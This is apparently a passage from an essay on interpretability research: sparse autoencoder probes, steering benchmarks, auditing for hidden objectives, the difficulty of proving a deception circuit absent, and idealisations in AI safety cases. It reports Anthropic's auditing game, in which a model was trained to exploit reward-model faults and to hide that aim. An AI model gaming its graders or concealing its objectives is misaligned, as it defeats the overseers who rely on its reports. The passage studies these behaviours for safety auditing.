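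Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded useful information. On held-out requests of the familiar kind, a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored only 0.0018 lower than one trained on the original activations, so a test on those requests alone would have made the loss look trivial. On the new requests, it scored 0.048 lower, and the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from under 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20.

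The result shows that these features made a poor detector, but it doesn't show why. Smith and colleagues point out that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the network's concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have struggled. Or the autoencoder may have missed some of the relevant concepts. They add that a method can succeed for reasons quite different from the ones its users had in mind.

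The features did help find a fault in the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main comparison, which helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on such tasks without an autoencoder. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that although they had wanted autoencoders to win, promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

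Work from 2026 has done little to change that verdict. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, accept that autoencoders may be a poor way to act on a concept researchers already have in mind, but argue that they are especially good at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. The question-mark feature fits this description. The distinction is reasonable, but claims about discovery also need baselines, and Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that some will be hard to beat.

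### Steering, and labels that are wrong

To steer a network is to change its activations so that its output moves in a wanted direction, for example towards mentioning baseball. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can hold one feature at a fixed value on every token. If h is the list of activations, z the feature's normal value, d its direction and α the chosen value, the new activations are

h + (α − z)d.

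In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a test of steering methods. A language network rates each steered text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the wanted concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept),

or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A fluent, obedient text that never mentions baseball scores nothing.

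Steering with sparse autoencoder features scored about 0.17 out of 2 on average, while asking the network to include the concept scored about 0.89. Asking is therefore the better method for anyone who just wants a text about baseball. The gap is weaker evidence about the features themselves, because developers train these networks to follow instructions, not to respond sensibly when someone forces a feature to a high value.

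Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that many of the features worked but had the wrong labels. They looked for new labels among the question tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the words in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom active in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and chose the steering strength separately for each feature.

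With labels from several of the sites, the autoencoder scored about as well as LoRA, a method that steers by training a small set of extra weights. Prompting still scored highest overall, but the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept. Part of the gain came from picking good features rather than from the new labels, since the selected features also steered better than randomly chosen ones when both kept their old labels. The result shows that some features steer well under the right label, but not how many do.

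Steering shows what happens when someone forces a feature's activation up, often well beyond its usual range. A label normally also describes what the feature responds to, so I think Jørgensen and Hansen go too far when they suggest that successful steering confirms a feature's true label.

Steering a network along a direction can work even when the direction's label is false. In an invented example, a company finds a direction that tracks formal writing but labels it "politeness". Raising it in the company's customer-service network cuts rude replies from 12% to 3%, because formal replies are usually polite. Nobody notices the error until the company uses the direction on a network that drafts legal letters, where it makes threats more formal without softening them.

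The drop from 12% to 3% is good evidence that raising this direction reduces rudeness in conversations like these, but it is little reason to label the direction "politeness" rather than "formality". A friendly message full of slang would test the label better. An account can also be true but have no practical use, as with the pizza algorithm, which doesn't help people add numbers faster.

### Anthropic's auditing game

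A harder practical test is to find something that another person has hidden in a network. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic organised such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high ratings from reward models, the automatic graders used in training, including by exploiting the graders' faults. The model learned of 52 supposed faults from invented documents. One was that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The team also trained the model not to admit its aim.

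Four teams then investigated the network without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the network and did not find the objective.

This is better evidence than most case studies offer, because the organisers knew the right answer and the teams didn't. But it is weak evidence of how much interpretability contributed. The training data described the graders' faults in plain English, and the unsuccessful team lacked the data as well as the weights, so the comparison can't show whether access to the data or to the weights made the difference.

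Two experiments from 2026 partly separate them. The AI agent that found a planted fault with a natural language autoencoder did so without the training data. *AuditBench*, by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, provides 56 networks with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, on which an AI investigator can try different sets of tools. Tools that look inside the network sometimes helped the investigator, but some tools that performed well by themselves did not help it at all. Interpretability can therefore find hidden aims, but on this benchmark the investigator did best with tools that only sent the network prompts and read the replies.

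In both experiments there was something to find, but a developer who audits a new network doesn't know whether there is. If a search finds nothing, the developer may have to decide how strongly that suggests there is nothing to find.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An account that covers only part of a network can show that something is present in the network, but showing that it is absent requires an account of nearly the whole network. In the same way, someone who sees a swan on one pond knows that the park has swans, but they would have to search nearly the whole park to know that it had none.

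We can quantify this with the earlier hypothetical case of analysts who examine 30% of a network and find no circuit for deception. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the network contained one, and that any such circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the network. Suppose also that the analysts always recognise the circuit if it is in the part they examine, and that they raise a false alarm on 1% of networks without one.

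| Share of the network examined | Probability of a deception circuit if they report one | Probability if they report nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 7.3% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 0.1% |

A positive report based on examining 30% of the network raises the probability from 10% to 77%, while a negative one lowers it only to 7.3%. Examining 99% of the network instead adds fairly little to the probability after a positive report, but makes the probability after a negative report about 65 times lower.

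The assumptions are optimistic. People explain the easy parts of a network first, and a circuit for deception might well be in the parts that are hard to explain. Analysts also have no agreed way to measure what share of a network they have examined. A positive report is strong evidence only if false alarms are rare. If analysts raised false alarms on 20% of networks without a deception circuit, a positive report after a 30% search would leave the probability that the network has one at about 14%. Analysts can check a positive report by intervening on the supposed circuit and seeing whether the deception stops, but they can't check a negative report this way because it identifies no circuit.

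Researchers can sometimes show that something is absent from a network without explaining the whole network, by proving that the unexplained part has too little effect to matter. A compact proof does this for a small network when it puts an upper bound on how much the unexplained part can change the output. No one has such a proof for large language models.

### Useful tools or full understanding

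Results like these have divided researchers over what interpretability should aim for. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out one position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks and now works directly on problems it thinks matter for the safety of future AI. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which can be tested today and resemble what researchers will eventually need. It also recommends starting each task with the simplest methods, such as prompting or a probe, and designing new ones only when those fail.

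Part of the argument is that researchers still do not fully understand neural networks. According to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda thinks networks are too complex and messy for interpretability to provide the robust guarantees that some people want. Another part is that researchers can fool themselves without an outside test, as his own team had just learned from its work on harmful intent. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example of a simple method succeeding. Anthropic wanted to know how a version of Claude would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested, and plain steering worked better than more complicated techniques.

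Smith and colleagues add that many goals may not require finding a network's true features, if it has any. A decent approximation might be enough to debug a strange failure or to notice that a network is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse networks, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants to understand fully how networks work, and he points to circuits that have become steadily simpler and more faithful. He argues that when several explanations fit the same behaviour, knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. He compares this to using a debugger to watch each step of a program instead of guessing from its output. He also argues that future systems will probably differ a lot from today's, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know whether it will still work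 then.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to choosing research by its expected use, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world. The people behind many projects that led nowhere couldn't have predicted the results either, so the argument supports funding some open-ended research more than it supports any particular project. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford answers the complaint that interpretability has been useless by listing improvements that came from it, such as better designs for language networks that followed from the discovery of induction heads.

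The two sides disagree more about research priorities for the next few years than about what to believe. Nanda's team is right that testing an explanation on a proxy task helps guard against accepting it just because it is appealing, and Gao's programme needs that check as much as any other. But the "politeness" example shows that success on a proxy task may be weak evidence about the mechanism, and the tasks people can test today may not resemble the ones that matter later. Gao has the better answer on how to establish that something is absent from a network, since this requires a nearly complete account, which a set of useful tools does not provide. However, nobody has a nearly complete account of a large network.

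### Idealisations in decisions about safety

People who decide whether to deploy an AI system can't wait for the dispute to end, and will have to rely on simplifications. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a way to make those simplifications explicit. They start from the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield's earlier *Understanding* (2026) connected such arguments with Elgin's philosophy, including her idea of felicitous falsehoods.

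Under their proposal, the people writing the safety case list every idealisation in it. Each idealisation gets a side-claim about why it is accurate enough for this decision, and a confidence assessment of how far to trust that side-claim. If the support is too weak, the idealisation becomes a "defeater", a reason to doubt the argument, and someone has to address it. The proposal separates idealisations from useful assumptions, which may turn out to be true.

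They tried the method on a fictional robot company that wants an AI agent to write its code. The top claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Part of the argument relied on an existing safety case from Google DeepMind. They found four candidate idealisations in it, such as treating an AI system's ability to act unnoticed as equivalent to a human's. None qualified. Three lacked evidence and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth.

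The search was therefore useful for finding weak points, but it did not show what a well-supported idealisation looks like in practice, and the case was too immature for the team to assign any levels of confidence. When they applied the method to the argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, they accepted some idealisations. One was to treat a network trained by current methods as a system whose goals nobody can fully inspect or list. This seems to be a factual claim rather than an idealisation, because their evidence for it, that nobody has yet devised the necessary interpretability techniques, is a reason to think it is true. If it is true, nobody can infer from a list of the goals found so far that a network has no dangerous ones.

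Barrett and colleagues set a demanding standard for the best case, in which people can test the system directly. Users of an idealisation then know how large its error is and when it breaks down, and can check both against the system. If a system is too complicated to test exhaustively, as large language networks are, users know the error only within the range they have tested.

Few accounts of networks include that information. Gao and colleagues' account of the quotation-mark circuit comes closer than most, so it shows what an entry in a safety case might contain.

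| What to record | Possible entry for the quotation-mark circuit |
|---|---|
| The deliberate inaccuracy | One of the attention head's internal signals is constant |
| What it makes clearer | How the head copies the right type of quotation mark |
| Size of the error | Fixing the signal raises the average prediction error by 0.000026 |
| Range tested | The training text |
| Conditions under which it breaks down | Still to be found |
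| Confidence that the error is acceptable | Still to be assessed, for a particular decision |

Even the measured error might not be enough, because it is an average. An increase of 0.000026 could mean a negligible error on every token, or an error of 1 on one token in about 38,000 and none on the rest. The second case might be unacceptable if that token were in the code for a robot's brakes. Someone judging that risk would need to know the largest errors as well as the average.

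The entry would also expire. Under the robot company's safety case, if the version of the AI system, the software around it or its permissions change, the agent can only propose code until the company has tested it again. An account of the agent's internals would also need to be tested again after any of these changes.
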